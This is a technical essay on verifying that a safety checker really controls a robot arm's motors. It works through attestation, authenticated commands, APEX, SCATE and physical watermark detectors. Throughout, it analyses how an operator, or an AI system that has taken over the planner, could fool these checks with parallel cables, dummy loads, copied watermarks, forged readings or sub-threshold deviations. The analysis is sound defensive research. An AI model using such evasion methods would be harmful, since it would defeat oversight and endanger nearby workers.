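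The closest match to a bypass is the attack that switched an actuator to manual control and sent it a single command. The detector caught 53% of these attacks. Some of the commands had no effect because the actuator was already in the requested state, so the figure may understate how well the detector picks up real movements. Still, a genuine valve should open in much the same way whether or not the command was authorised.

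### Parts wear out and people replace them

Pairing relies on the parts staying as they were at enrolment. But a motor's bearings wear, its grease thickens in the cold, and a technician may fit a heavier tool to the arm. Ahmed and colleagues accept that any hardware fingerprint changes with age. If the authority sets a wide tolerance to allow for this, more spare motors will also pass, but a narrow tolerance will fail genuine motors that have aged.

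Attestation keys also change with every security update, and reissuing certificates each time would be a burden, so Sakurai ties the organisation's certificate to the processor's number instead. The organisation has to revoke the certificate when it sells or retires a machine. A verifier that doesn't check for revocation could keep accepting a checker years after it left the factory.

Replacing a broken part gives an attacker a larger opening, because the new part has to be paired before the arm can return to work. Suppose the operator reports a faulty drive and asks a technician to enrol a replacement that is actually a dummy load on a bench. The register will then list the dummy as the arm's drive, and it will pass every later check. The operator doesn't need to forge a key, and the technician is authorised to break any seal that has to be broken.

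The authority could insist that its own inspector carry out every new pairing. If it oversees 2,000 arms and each needs one new pairing a year, the inspector would have to make eight visits every working day, and each arm would stand idle until the inspector arrived. The authority could instead delegate the job to approved technicians, as European countries did with tachograph workshops, some of which belonged to the haulage companies they certified. It could make abuse harder at little cost by demanding the old part back and investigating arms that need re-pairing unusually often.

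### The right checker in the right arm

Suppose every part is the original, the register is correct, nobody has copied a key, and the inspector has confirmed that the registered checker is in the cabinet and connected to the registered drive and motor. If the operator then opens a parallel route (arrangement 3), every identity is still correct.

Parno's notation shows where the reasoning fails. Pairing replaces the authority's faulty assumption, Presented(*v*, *a*) → Gates(*v*, *a*), with two steps:

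- Paired(*v*, *a*) → On(*v*, *a*)
- On(*v*, *a*) → Gates(*v*, *a*)

Here, On(*v*, *a*) means that checker *v* is installed in the machine that contains actuator *a*. Better labels, PUFs, registers and fingerprints make the first step more reliable. They don't affect the second step, which is false whenever a parallel route exists.

The same applies to any future method of identification. Adding a cable doesn't change the identity of the checker, the casing, the drive or the motor, so any test that depends only on those identities gives the same result before and after. The authority can use identity to determine which checker answered, but not which commands control the motor.

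## What if the actuator accepts only commands the checker has authenticated?

Even with attestation, timing and pairing, the motor drive obeys any command that reaches it, so the operator can bypass the checker and the arm still works. This changes if the drive moves the motor only on commands that carry proof of the checker's approval.

Ordinary equipment rarely requires authenticated commands. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites surveys that found many field devices in industrial control systems accept commands with weak authentication or none.

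### One command, step by step

The usual proof is a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can compute the tag and check it, and nobody else can do either. With the robot arm it could work like this:

1. **Key set-up.** At installation, the checker and the drive agree on a secret key *K* and store it where nobody can read it out. Each arm needs its own key, or one opened drive would expose them all. The operator must never learn *K*, because anyone who has it can approve commands.
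2. **Start-up.** Each time the arm powers up, the two exchange random numbers and derive a session key *S* from them and *K*. The command counter starts again at zero.
3. **A command.** The checker compares command *c* with the safety rule. If *c* passes, the checker sends the next counter value *i*, the command, and the tag MAC(*S*; *i*, *c*). The drive recomputes the tag and moves the motor only if the tags match and *i* is higher than the last value it accepted.
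4. **A replay.** The operator records command 5,001 and sends it again. The tag is correct, but the drive has already accepted number 5,001 and discards the copy. Changing the number to 6,000 makes the tag wrong.
5. **Loss of the checker.** Valid commands stop arriving. After a few missed cycles the drive brings the motor to a halt.

The counter has to be long enough not to run out. Some drives take a new command 1,000 times a second, and at that rate a 32-bit counter runs out after 50 days. A 64-bit counter lasts more than 500 million years.

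A counter doesn't stop the operator from delaying a command. Suppose the checker approves a fast swing while nobody is near the arm. The operator intercepts that command and all later ones, then delivers the swing command a minute later, when a worker has stepped in. The drive accepts it because the tag is correct and the number is the next one due. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025), a design for unmanned military vehicles, limits such delays with a timestamp in each message. The receiver discards duplicates and anything outside a 400-millisecond window. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the arm would need a much shorter window. The drive could also discard *S* whenever it halts for lack of commands, so that the delayed command would no longer work.

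Electricity substations have a standard for this kind of check, IEC 62351-6. According to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), the receiving device recomputes the tag on each message and immediately discards the message if the tags differ. The check must be fast, because *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) gives a limit of 1–2 milliseconds for operating a circuit breaker, including all network and processing delays. The standard once recommended digital signatures, but its 2020 revision adopted message authentication codes (MACs), which are faster. But the standard uses one key for a whole group of devices, so any of them can produce a valid tag. For the arm, only the checker and the drive should hold the key.

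### A disconnected checker becomes a stopped arm

In the earlier example, the operator ran a cable from the planner straight to the drive on Tuesday. Commands sent over that cable now lack the checker's tags, so the drive rejects them and the arm doesn't move. The second cable, run to the service port on Wednesday, fails for the same reason, unless the port offers a manual mode or firmware update that skips the check.

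This works without the authority receiving or judging any message. An attestation from a checker on the shelf looks the same as before, but an operator who wants the arm to move must now send every command through the checker. The operator could leave the checker on the shelf and run long cables to it, and the claim that the checker is in the command path would still be true.

The authority's faulty axiom, Presented(*v*, *a*) → Gates(*v*, *a*), gives way to a better one:

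Keyed(*v*, *a*) → Gates(*v*, *a*).

Keyed(*v*, *a*) means that actuator *a* moves only on commands tagged with a key it shares only with checker *v*. The authority still needs evidence that the drive enforces this and that *a* is what moves the arm.

The operator can also leave the commands alone and feed false input to the checker's sensors. If the checker allows high speed only when nobody is within reach, a false "nobody here" signal makes it approve and tag a dangerous swing that hurts a worker, even though the in-path claim is true.

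### APEX: proof that a piece of code ran

If the authority also attested the drive, it would learn which code is in the drive's memory, but not whether that code ever ran. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes a design meant to prove that code has run on very cheap microcontrollers, which have only a few kilobytes of memory. The design is known as APEX, although the 2019 text calls it VAPE.

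The verifier sends a challenge and the memory addresses of the code and its output. The device runs the code from the first instruction to the last. A trusted routine in read-only memory then computes

*H* = HMAC(KDF(*K*, challenge), code, output, metadata),

where HMAC is a common type of MAC and KDF derives a one-time key from the device's secret key *K*. The metadata includes the challenge, the addresses and a one-bit flag called EXEC, which no software can write.

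Added hardware sets the EXEC flag to 1 when the processor reaches the code's first instruction. It resets the flag to 0 if an interrupt occurs during the run, if the processor leaves the code early, or if anything alters the code, the output or the challenge before the device has computed *H*. Only restarting the code can set the flag back to 1. The verifier knows what the code should be, so it can compute *H* with EXEC at 1 and compare the result with the device's.

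APEX and the attestation system beneath it add little hardware: 44 registers and 302 lookup tables, the basic logic units of a programmable chip. The processor itself has 691 registers and 1,904 lookup tables, so the increases are about 6% and 16%. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report 2% and 12% because they compare against a chip that already has the attestation hardware. The code runs no slower, but computing the proof takes about 900 milliseconds if code and output fill the chip's 8 kilobytes of program memory. The team also used software to prove that the hardware design meets its specification.

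The APEX paper demonstrates the system on a fire sensor with a buzzer. To sound the alarm, the code writes a 1 to the memory address that controls the buzzer, waits two seconds and writes a 0. According to the paper, APEX can be used to build sensors and actuators that "cannot lie", even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device.

APEX's threat model excludes physical attacks, and its proof covers only what happens up to the chip's output pin. If somebody cuts the buzzer's wire, the device still returns a valid proof, but the buzzer doesn't sound. The proof also covers only one run, so other software could write to the buzzer's address a second later without invalidating it. For the drive, APEX could show that the tag-checking routine ran when the authority asked, but it couldn't rule out other code moving the motor between requests. To prevent that, the drive's hardware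 would have to let only that routine write to the motor's control pins.

### Checking half the commands

*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) puts the checker inside the computer that controls the machine. Its system, SCATE, uses TrustZone, a mode on many ARM processors that ordinary software can't tamper with. The processor switches into this mode, compares a command with rules such as a speed limit, and blocks the command if it breaks them.

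The switching is slow, taking about 66 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi running Linux and 2 milliseconds on a simulated smaller processor. The SCATE rover's control program sends four commands every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four took 261 milliseconds. A program that misses its deadline can make the machine unstable, so SCATE checks a random subset of the commands.

Choosing the subset is a game between the designer and an attacker. The designer gives each command a weight for its importance, and a linear program finds how often to check each combination, assuming that the attacker responds in the most damaging way. Hasan and Mohan capped the checks at half of the commands and weighted them equally:

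| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Mean delay before detection | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 1 cycle | 3 cycles |
| Flight controller | 2 of 5 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles |
| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 3 cycles | 12 cycles |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles |

All four machines met their deadlines this way, and SCATE used 30–47% less processor time than checking everything.

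The unchecked commands go straight to the motors. Hasan and Mohan state in their abstract that only verified commands reach the physical system, but they concede in their discussion that an attacker can still send false commands in place of the unchecked ones. They argue that inertia limits the damage. When an attacker turned off a drone's propellers in their simulation, the drone lost only a little height before SCATE intervened. This is less reassuring for a robot arm beside a person. Their arm had a 250-millisecond cycle, so a mean delay of three cycles lasts 0.75 seconds, and a delay of twelve cycles lasts 3 seconds.

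The delay comes from switching one processor between two modes. A checker on its own board avoids the switch and can examine every command. SCATE's threat model also excludes attackers with physical access. Its motor board takes commands from a simple data bus, and an owner who connected another computer to that bus would bypass TrustZone.

### Recent designs check one step too early

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 authenticate commands, but usually at a gateway in front of the equipment. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) explains that older industrial controllers need this because they can't verify who sent a command. It puts a proxy in front of the controller to block any type of command that the policy doesn't list, but the controller itself still doesn't authenticate the commands it receives.

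*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that protects an excavator taking instructions from a language model. The gateway issues a one-use "lease", which is a message authentication code (MAC) over the approved action, the exact motion, the machine's measured position, the operator's current permissions and an expiry time. It checks all of these again just before the motion starts. In simulation, the gateway admitted all 120 legitimate requests and no unauthorised ones in 552 attack cases, whereas a system without checks let 504 through. But the proof assumes that the gateway is the only route to the actuators and that the attacker has no direct access to them.

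*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason to move the last check closer to the machine. An operator may pause a production line after a gateway has approved a command but before the command takes effect. A check that relied on a copy of the line's state missed pauses that came from a few to more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state caught these pauses.

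Their best version attaches a state number to each command, and the controller refuses the command if its own number has changed. This catches even a pause that somebody has since undone. They tested it on software controllers and don't claim that it certifies safety. A motor drive could use the same method, because the drive has the latest information on whether its motor is stopped.

### The motor can't check a tag

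A processor inside the drive verifies the command's tag and then switches the power transistors that connect the supply to the motor's windings. Neither the transistors nor the windings can authenticate what they receive. Wherever the designer puts the last key, the component that holds it passes an unauthenticated signal, or power, to the next component.

*ZeloS* (2025), a research vehicle for automated driving, shows how many steps there can be between a command and a motor. Each of its drive modules has a control unit, which sends commands to separate controllers for the driving and steering motors. If a designer put the authentication key in the control unit, an owner could bypass it by connecting directly to the motor controllers. If the key were in the motor controllers, the owner could connect another controller to the motors.

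An owner of the robot arm can likewise disconnect the motor from the authenticated drive and connect an ordinary one. Keyed(*v*, *a*) is still true of the old drive, but that drive no longer moves the arm. How much the owner has to rebuild depends on where the power electronics are:

| Design | Easiest bypass | What the owner must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a gateway before an ordinary drive | Plug a cable into the drive | Nothing |
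| Key in a separate drive | Connect another drive to the motor's leads | A drive tuned to this motor, with a signal for the motor's position |
| Checker and drive in one locked enclosure | The same | The same |
| The same enclosure, with a sensor that erases the key if anyone opens it | The same | The same, since the owner doesn't need to open it |
| Drive built into the motor's housing | Open the housing and wire to the windings, or replace the motor | New electronics inside the motor, or a new motor that fits the joint |
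| Built-in drive that erases its key if anyone opens the housing | The same | The same, plus a second intact unit if the checker must still find a working drive |

Putting the checker and the drive in one enclosure adds little. It protects the link between them, which the tags already protect, but the motor's leads still come out of the box. Tamper response helps only if the owner has to open the thing it guards, so it belongs around the motor. Even there it can't stop current in the windings from turning the motor, but it does mean the owner can't open the housing, add a hidden connection and still keep the genuine electronics in service.

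An owner who replaces the whole motor also avoids the tamper sensor, and can keep the registered motor on a bench as a dummy load for the checker.

### Is it still worth doing?

If the drive refuses unauthenticated commands and firmware, an AI system that has taken over the planner can only submit commands to the checker or persuade a person to rebuild the arm, because malware can't physically replace the drive. Command authentication at the drive therefore comes close to securing the claim that the checker is in the command path, provided the attacker can't alter the hardware itself.

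Authenticating commands mainly makes the attack more expensive for an owner, who needs a set of power electronics for each joint that is to move without approval, instead of one cable. If the replacement electronics are poorly tuned, the arm may shake or miss its position. This matters to an owner who removed the checker to speed up production, because a faster arm is no use if it drops parts. The owner may also lose the manufacturer's warranty and support.

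None of this would stop a determined company with a good technician. Drives are ordinary commercial products, and a conversion kit for a common model of arm would probably sell, as the tachograph devices did. If the drive is separate from the motor, the owner could also fit a switch to the motor's leads and change back to the original drive before each inspection, but a built-in drive has no exposed leads to switch.

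Inspection also becomes easier, because the inspector can ignore the data connections and look for a second source of power to the motor. A spare drive and its thick cables are harder to hide than a network lead, although a replacement motor of the same model might look no different from the original.

### Should the arm stop when its checker fails?

The defence works only if the drive does not move the motor without the checker, so every fault in the checker or its cable stops the arm. If one message in a million arrived damaged, at 1,000 messages a second, a drive that halted at the first bad message would stop about every 17 minutes. A drive that waited for three in a row would almost never stop by accident if the errors were independent, and a hand moving at 2 metres a second would travel only 6 millimetres during the wait. Real interference comes in bursts, so this drive would stop by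 accident more often than that.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (Amorim, Kann and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol checker that triggers a fail-safe whenever a controller sends a command out of turn, such as one to store an item in a full warehouse. The paper assumes that fail-safes are always safe. That is plausible for a warehouse crane, but a drone that stops its propellers falls, and a syringe pump that stops may withhold a drug the patient needs.

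How the machine stops also matters. Heydari Shahna and colleagues simulated an excavator that lost its authorisation while swinging a bucket loaded with more than a tonne of soil. Stopping it abruptly by freezing the target position overloaded the swing drive for up to 3.2 seconds, and the machine swung back by as much as 25 degrees. A planned, gradual stop used about three quarters of the available torque and settled within 2.1 seconds instead of 6.3. However, when the bucket was already emptying, the gradual stop dropped up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil in the wrong place, compared with 0.24 for the abrupt stop. Computing the plan typically took 142 milliseconds, during which the simulation paused the excavator, whereas a real one would have kept moving.

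For the arm, the checker could approve a stopping motion along with each command, and the drive could store it so that a suitable stop is ready if the checker fails. Stopping is usually the right choice for an arm near people, as long as the brakes hold the load. The emergency stop should work without a tag, even though this lets anybody halt the arm, because a delayed stop is worse than an unnecessary one.

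If the arm pins someone against a fixture, rescuers need to be able to move it with or without a checker. A mechanical brake release lets them push it by hand without giving the operator a powered bypass. Technicians also need to move an arm under power while they repair its checker. The drive could allow this at very low speed and count each use, but it would have to enforce the speed limit itself, because an override that permitted full speed would be a built-in bypass of the checker.

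Repairs become slower and more expensive, because someone the authority trusts has to install a key in each new drive. If the motor has a built-in drive with tamper response, even replacing a worn bearing may erase the key, and the owner then has to return the unit to the manufacturer or buy another. Honest owners face the same delays and expense, and a factory that loses a day's production to a failed checker has a reason other than cheating to want an ordinary drive.

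## Can the machine's own motion show that the checker is in the path?

An owner can bypass even an authenticated drive by fitting an ordinary drive to the motor. But the arm has to move to do its unapproved work, and a sensor can record the movement. If the checker could leave a recognisable mark on the arm's movement, the authority would have evidence from outside the checker that it is in the path.

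*OAT* (2018), a scheme for attesting what embedded devices do, uses a robot arm to show why a report on the code is not enough. A remote controller orders the arm to a position, but an attacker has corrupted the arm's data so that it does something else. Existing attestation methods mostly check that the code is unchanged, so they don't detect this. The arm reports success, and the controller may then order other arms to start the next step, which can cause further damage.

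A physical challenge is one whose answer must appear in the machine's measurable behaviour. For the arm it could work like this:

1. **Seed.** The authority draws a random seed and encrypts it for the registered checker, so that the operator can't read it on the way.
2. **Variation.** The checker expands the seed into a long sequence of small random numbers and adds one to each approved command. It tests the sum against the safety rule, because a command just inside a speed limit could exceed the limit with the variation on top.
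3. **Motion.** The drive carries out the varied commands. An independent sensor records the movement and sends its readings to the authority without passing them through anything the operator controls.
4. **Comparison.** The checker sends a signed log of the commands it approved. The authority regenerates the variation from the seed and looks for it in the readings.

If the checker is on a shelf and the planner drives the arm through another cable, any variation the checker introduces never reaches the arm. The valve and pump fingerprints that Ahmed and colleagues measured can show which device moved. A physical challenge also tests whether the checker influenced the movement.

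### A measurement encoded in the order of operations

In *PAtt*, Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues (2019) did a form of this on a real robot arm run by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. PLCs typically lack the hardware for ordinary remote attestation, so PAtt carries the evidence in the arm's movements.

The PLC measures its own memory, both software and data, and uses the result to choose small changes in its sequence of operations. These changes don't affect the physical process, but each sequence produces a distinct trace of sensor readings. The verifier accepts the PLC if the trace fits the sequence that the correct memory contents would produce.

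If an arm has to tighten eight screws and the order doesn't matter for the job, there are 8! = 40,320 possible orders. A program that couldn't compute the right measurement would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of guessing the right order. It would take 13 screws to make a lucky guess at least as unlikely as guessing a 32-bit value, which has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance.

Ghaeini and colleagues tested attackers who changed the PLC's logic to alter the process, reported false sensor readings, or did both. PAtt detected the tested attacks with an accuracy of 97%. That is good for a demonstration, but accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed attacks. If the errors were all false alarms, an authority that checked 2,000 honest arms once a day would have to investigate about 60 of them each time.

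PAtt starts with a controller that is known to run the arm and tests whether its code is correct. The safety authority already knows that the checker's code is correct, but wants to know whether the checker controls the arm. The same link between measurement and motion could help, but a checker that rearranged the work would have to understand the task, which would make it much more complex than a module that accepts or rejects one command at a time. Adding a small random number to each command would not require the checker to understand the task.

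### Finding the variation in the noise

Control engineers call such an addition a physical watermark. Its effect on the arm follows from one equation, in which the letters have new meanings:

*y* = *G*(*u* + *w* + *a*) + *n*.

Here *y* is the sensor reading, *u* the approved command, *w* the checker's variation, *a* anything else that reaches the motor, and *n* the noise. *G* is the arm's response, simplified to a single number that converts a command into a movement. The authority knows *u* from the checker's log and *w* from the seed, and has measured *G* beforehand.

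The authority first subtracts the expected effect of the approved commands:

*z* = *y* − *Gu* = *Gw* + *Ga* + *n*.

It then multiplies each *z* by the matching *Gw* and averages the products over *N* readings to get the correlation. Let σ be the typical size of the noise, and let ρ be the average square of *Gw* divided by the average square of the noise. After division by σ and by the typical size of *Gw*, the correlation has an expected value of √ρ if the variation reaches the motor and 0 if it doesn't. Its standard deviation is about 1/√*N* in both cases.

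The authority can put its threshold halfway between 0 and √ρ. A normally distributed quantity strays more than 3.72 standard deviations in one direction about once in 10,000 times. To keep both false alarms and misses at 0.01%, the gap between the two expected values must therefore be 3.72 + 3.72 standard deviations wide:

√ρ = (3.72 + 3.72)/√*N*, so *N* = (3.72 + 3.72)²/ρ.

If the variation has 1% of the noise power, *N* is about 5,500 readings, or 55 seconds at 100 readings a second. Such a variation is a tenth the size of the noise. If the sensor is typically off by 1 millimetre, the variation moves the hand by about 0.1 millimetres, which is too little to see in a single reading.

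The 1% variation has to be present in the arm's motion. A heavy arm smooths out rapid changes, so the checker may need to vary its commands by more than 1%. The noise also has to be independent from one reading to the next. If the floor shakes slowly, neighbouring readings contain much the same error, and the test takes longer.

Without the log of approved commands, the authority would have to treat the arm's normal work as noise. If the hand typically moved 3 centimetres either way, that movement would have 900 times the power of the sensor noise, and 55 seconds would become 14 hours. Filtering out the slower movements would shorten this time, but using the log is much easier.

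### What watermarks cost

Mo and Sinopoli developed physical watermarking to expose replay attacks, in which an attacker hides sabotage by feeding old sensor readings to the control room. The operator adds random noise to the commands and checks whether the system responds to the noise as its dynamical model predicts (*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, 2019).

The usual test statistic adds up squared residuals. A residual is the difference between a reading and the model's prediction, here called *r*. With one sensor, the chi-squared detector computes

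*g* = Σ *r*²/σ²

over a window of *N* readings, where σ² is the normal variance of the residual. On average *g* equals *N* if nothing is wrong, and the detector raises an alarm when *g* is too large.

Without a watermark, this detector can miss a replay completely. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on a matrix that combines the machine's dynamics with those of its controller and estimator. The detector is useful only if this matrix is unstable, because the mismatch between replayed readings and predictions then keeps growing until the detector catches it.

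Suppose the arm's operator replays a recording of the same repetitive job. The recording contains an old variation and lacks the current one, so the residual contains both, and the expected value of *g* rises from *N* to *N*(1 + 2ρ). At ρ = 0.01, the increase is only 2%, and detecting it with the same error rates takes about 277,000 readings, or 46 minutes. The correlation detects the same replay in 55 seconds because it tests for one particular sequence instead of a general excess of noise.

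*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) derives the optimal detector from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The detector compares how likely the readings would be if they were current with how likely they would be if they were replayed. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks. To test only whether a known variation is present in normally distributed noise, the optimal detector uses the correlation between the readings and that variation.

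Watermarks make the machine work slightly worse. Engineers often measure this by the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) cost, a weighted average of squared errors in the machine's state and squared commands. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) states that this cost rises linearly with the watermark's covariance, which for a single command is its power. In the paper's simulated example, the watermark added 40% to the cost. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, the average information a detector could use to recognise a replay fell towards zero without the watermark but stayed above a minimum with it. That minimum also grew linearly with the watermark's power.

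The authority can therefore choose between a shorter test and better control during the test. *N* is inversely proportional to ρ, while the loss of control quality is proportional to ρ, so halving the length of the test doubles the loss while it runs. A wobble of 0.1 millimetres probably wouldn't affect a welding robot, but it might affect a machine that places tiny electronic parts.

PLC Watermarking, by Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues (2021), varies the timing instead. The PLC adds a random delay to its control logic, which changes how long each run of its program takes. A monitor estimates that time from the PLC's network messages. The delay acts as a nonce, so the monitor can detect messages that are replayed or come from an impostor. However, the monitor checks only the messages, so a checker that added the right delays but sent its commands to a dummy load would pass.

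### An unapproved command on top

The correlation shows that the checker's signal reaches the motor, but not that it is the only signal that does. If the operator adds a command *a* without knowing *w*, the products of *Ga* and *Gw* are positive as often as negative and average to zero, so the expected correlation is still √ρ.

If a second cable pushes the hand 1 centimetre off course for half a second during the 55-second test, the correlation still passes more than 99% of the time. A half-metre swing would overwhelm the correlation and make the result little better than chance, so the test can't reliably detect even a swing that large.

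To find the addition, the authority has to compare the whole motion with what the checker approved. It subtracts the effect of the variation as well:

*r* = *y* − *G*(*u* + *w*) = *Ga* + *n*.

If the arm runs only approved commands, the residual *r* is only noise, so the average of *r*²/σ² is close to 1. An unapproved command raises the average. The whole-motion test is the same chi-squared detector, but here the sensor readings are genuine and the authority is looking for an extra command.

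The equation also covers an operator who disconnects the checker and sends a different command *b* through another cable. The motor then receives *b* in place of *u* + *w*, which is the same as adding *a* = *b* − *u* − *w*. The two tests respond differently to each kind of bypass:

| What reaches the motor | *a* | Expected correlation | Residual *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's output alone | 0 | √ρ | *n* |
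| The approved commands, by another cable | −*w* | 0 | *n* − *Gw* |
| Different commands, by another cable | *b* − *u* − *w* | 0 | *G*(*b* − *u* − *w*) + *n* |
| The checker's output plus an unapproved command | *a* | √ρ | *Ga* + *n* |

The correlation is much better than the whole-motion test at detecting that the checker's signal is missing. If the operator sends exactly the approved commands by another cable, the correlation detects the missing variation in 55 seconds, while the whole-motion test needs about three hours. But only the whole-motion test gives reliable evidence when a second cable adds something to the approved commands.

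How long the whole-motion test takes depends on the size of the addition. With a perfect model, a sensor that is typically off by 1 millimetre, 100 readings a second and the same error rates of 0.01%, it takes:

| Typical deviation from the approved motion | Power relative to the noise | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 100% | 2 seconds |
| 0.3 millimetres | 10% | 2 minutes |
| 0.1 millimetres | 1% | 3 hours |

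A few readings are enough to detect a large deviation, such as the hand crossing half a metre at full speed when the checker approved a slow movement. The movements most likely to hurt a bystander are therefore the easiest to detect, provided the authority has a good model of the arm.

### The model is never perfect

If the authority's estimate of the arm's response is *Ĝ* and the true response is *G*, the residual becomes

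*r* = (*G* − *Ĝ*)(*u* + *w*) + *Ga* + *n*.

The first term grows with the movement. A 1% error in the model leaves 10 millimetres unexplained after a movement of 1 metre, ten times the sensor noise. The authority has to raise its threshold to avoid accusing honest operators, and an unapproved command can then go undetected if its effect stays below the higher threshold. The arm's response also changes as it stretches out or picks something up. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) extends watermarking to systems whose behaviour changes over time.

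Lesi, Juliato and colleagues (2021), in *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems*, consider attackers who send commands alongside the genuine ones, for example by plugging into a diagnostic port. This is similar to the arm's second cable. They note that residuals are never constantly zero, even in a healthy system, and that a side wind or a sloping road can make a car look as if it is under attack. Their detector uses measurements from other control loops to recognise such disturbances and adjust its thresholds. They tested it on the speed control of a networked electric motor and on a simulated lane-keeping system.

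A detector for the arm could likewise account for what the gripper is holding. But if the operator supplies that information, they could explain away a suspicious residual by falsely reporting a heavy load.

*TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies whole-motion checking to industrial robot arms. It describes the intended motion as a graph of timed events and compares it with events and joint measurements from the real arm. On an open-source arm, this increased memory use by at most 2.30% and running time by at most 0.14%, so computation is hardly an obstacle. The evaluation tested detection by changing parameters that govern the motion, which is a different attack from connecting a second drive.

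A machine can also hurt someone with almost no motion. An arm that already presses against a fixture can press much harder while moving less than a millimetre. A camera would miss this, so the authority would need a force sensor or a measurement of the motor current.

### Staying below the threshold

An operator who knows about the test can keep each deviation too small to trigger it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) studies how much damage such attackers can do without raising an alarm.

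They distinguish between stateless and stateful tests. A stateless test looks at each residual separately and raises an alarm if |*r*| exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 4 millimetres, an attacker can hold the arm 3.9 millimetres off course indefinitely. A stateful test remembers earlier residuals. One common version, CUSUM, keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

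*S* ← max(0, *S* + |*r*| − β).

The constant β is slightly larger than the average |*r*| in normal operation, so the total *S* usually stays low, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold τ. To avoid the alarm for *k* readings, an attacker must keep the average |*r*| at or below β + τ/*k*. If β is 1 millimetre and τ is 20 millimetres, the limit is 1.02 millimetres over ten seconds at 100 readings a second.

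Urbina and colleagues demonstrated the difference between stateful and stateless tests in a room-sized water treatment plant. They made an acid-dosing pump ignore its "off" commands while reporting that it was off. Only the stateful test detected this. The vast majority of detectors in their survey of earlier work used stateless tests.

A steady error of 1 millimetre is unlikely to injure anyone near a robot arm. It could matter more in a process where small errors accumulate, such as dosing a chemical. The acceptable threshold therefore depends on how much harm a deviation can do before the test detects it.

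### Copying the checker's output

An operator can defeat the correlation test without guessing the variation. The checker's output is *u* + *w*, and the operator knows *u* because the planner sent it. Subtracting *u* from the output gives *w*, which the operator can add to any command *b* before sending it to the arm through the bypass. The motion then contains the correct variation, and the correlation is still √ρ.

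Command authentication doesn't prevent this, because the operator only has to read the checker's commands, not forge them. Encrypting the link between the checker and the authenticated drive hides *w* on the cable, but the operator can connect that drive to a motor on a bench and measure the current or the motion, perhaps with a much better sensor than the authority's.

Checking for a delay is unlikely to help. A simple circuit can copy a command in well under a millisecond. Readings taken 100 times a second are 10 milliseconds apart, and a heavy arm takes longer than that to respond.

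The whole-motion test still works against a copied variation. The motor now receives *b* + *w*, so *a* = *b* − *u* and the residual is *G*(*b* − *u*) + *n*. The test detects any noticeable difference between *b* and what the checker approved. If there is none, the arm is doing what the checker approved. The in-path claim is still false because the command came by another route, but workers are in no more danger during the test than if the claim were true.

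So the authority could run the whole-motion test without any variation if it trusted the sensor. The variation mainly serves to date the sensor's readings. A recording of last week's shift can match this week's approved commands perfectly, but it contains last week's random numbers.

### Forging the answer

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, played recorded normal readings to the plant's monitoring systems while the machines ran at destructive speeds. A watermark would make that kind of replay much easier to detect. It does little against an operator who can read the checker's output and compute new readings from it:

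*y*′ = *Ĝ*(*u* + *w*) + *n*′,

where *n*′ is artificial noise. If the operator can put *y*′ in place of the real readings, both tests pass while the real arm does something else. A good enough simulation leaves no statistical difference to find. The forged readings may even be ready before the real arm would have moved, because the operator sees each command before the arm's weight has had time to respond.

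Watermarking research usually avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker can't learn the variation. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's dynamic watermarking, honest actuators add private random noise to their own inputs and test the reports of sensors that may be dishonest. The assumption fails for the robot arm because the owner controls the wiring on both sides of the actuator.

An operator can also produce genuine readings from the wrong machine. The displaced checker drives a second arm of the same model in another room, and the sensor monitors that arm. Both tests pass because the second arm follows the approved commands with the variation added. A second arm costs more than a spare motor on a bench as a dummy load, and it is needed because the load has to look right as well as draw the right current. But the operator may already own another arm that does the same job all day.

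### A machine that stands still

An idle arm doesn't respond to a challenge. Its brakes may be on, and even with them off, joint friction can absorb a variation of a tenth of a millimetre. The checker could command a larger test movement, but only if the area is clear and the arm isn't holding something fragile. Some other machines allow even less test movement. For example, a syringe pump that is meant to be off shouldn't push any drug into a patient to prove that its checker is connected.

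An operator could exploit this by reporting that the arm is idle whenever the authority sends a challenge. The authority's best response is probably a sensor that records continuously. The whole-motion test is most sensitive when the machine is supposed to do nothing. If the checker has approved no commands, *u* and *w* are both zero, so the model error is multiplied by zero and the residual is *Ga* + *n*. Any clear movement must then have come from a bypass, or from somebody who pushed the arm or released its brake.

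No motion test can reveal a second cable that carries no commands during the test, because with *a* = 0 the readings are the same whether or not the cable exists.

### Which arm is the sensor watching?

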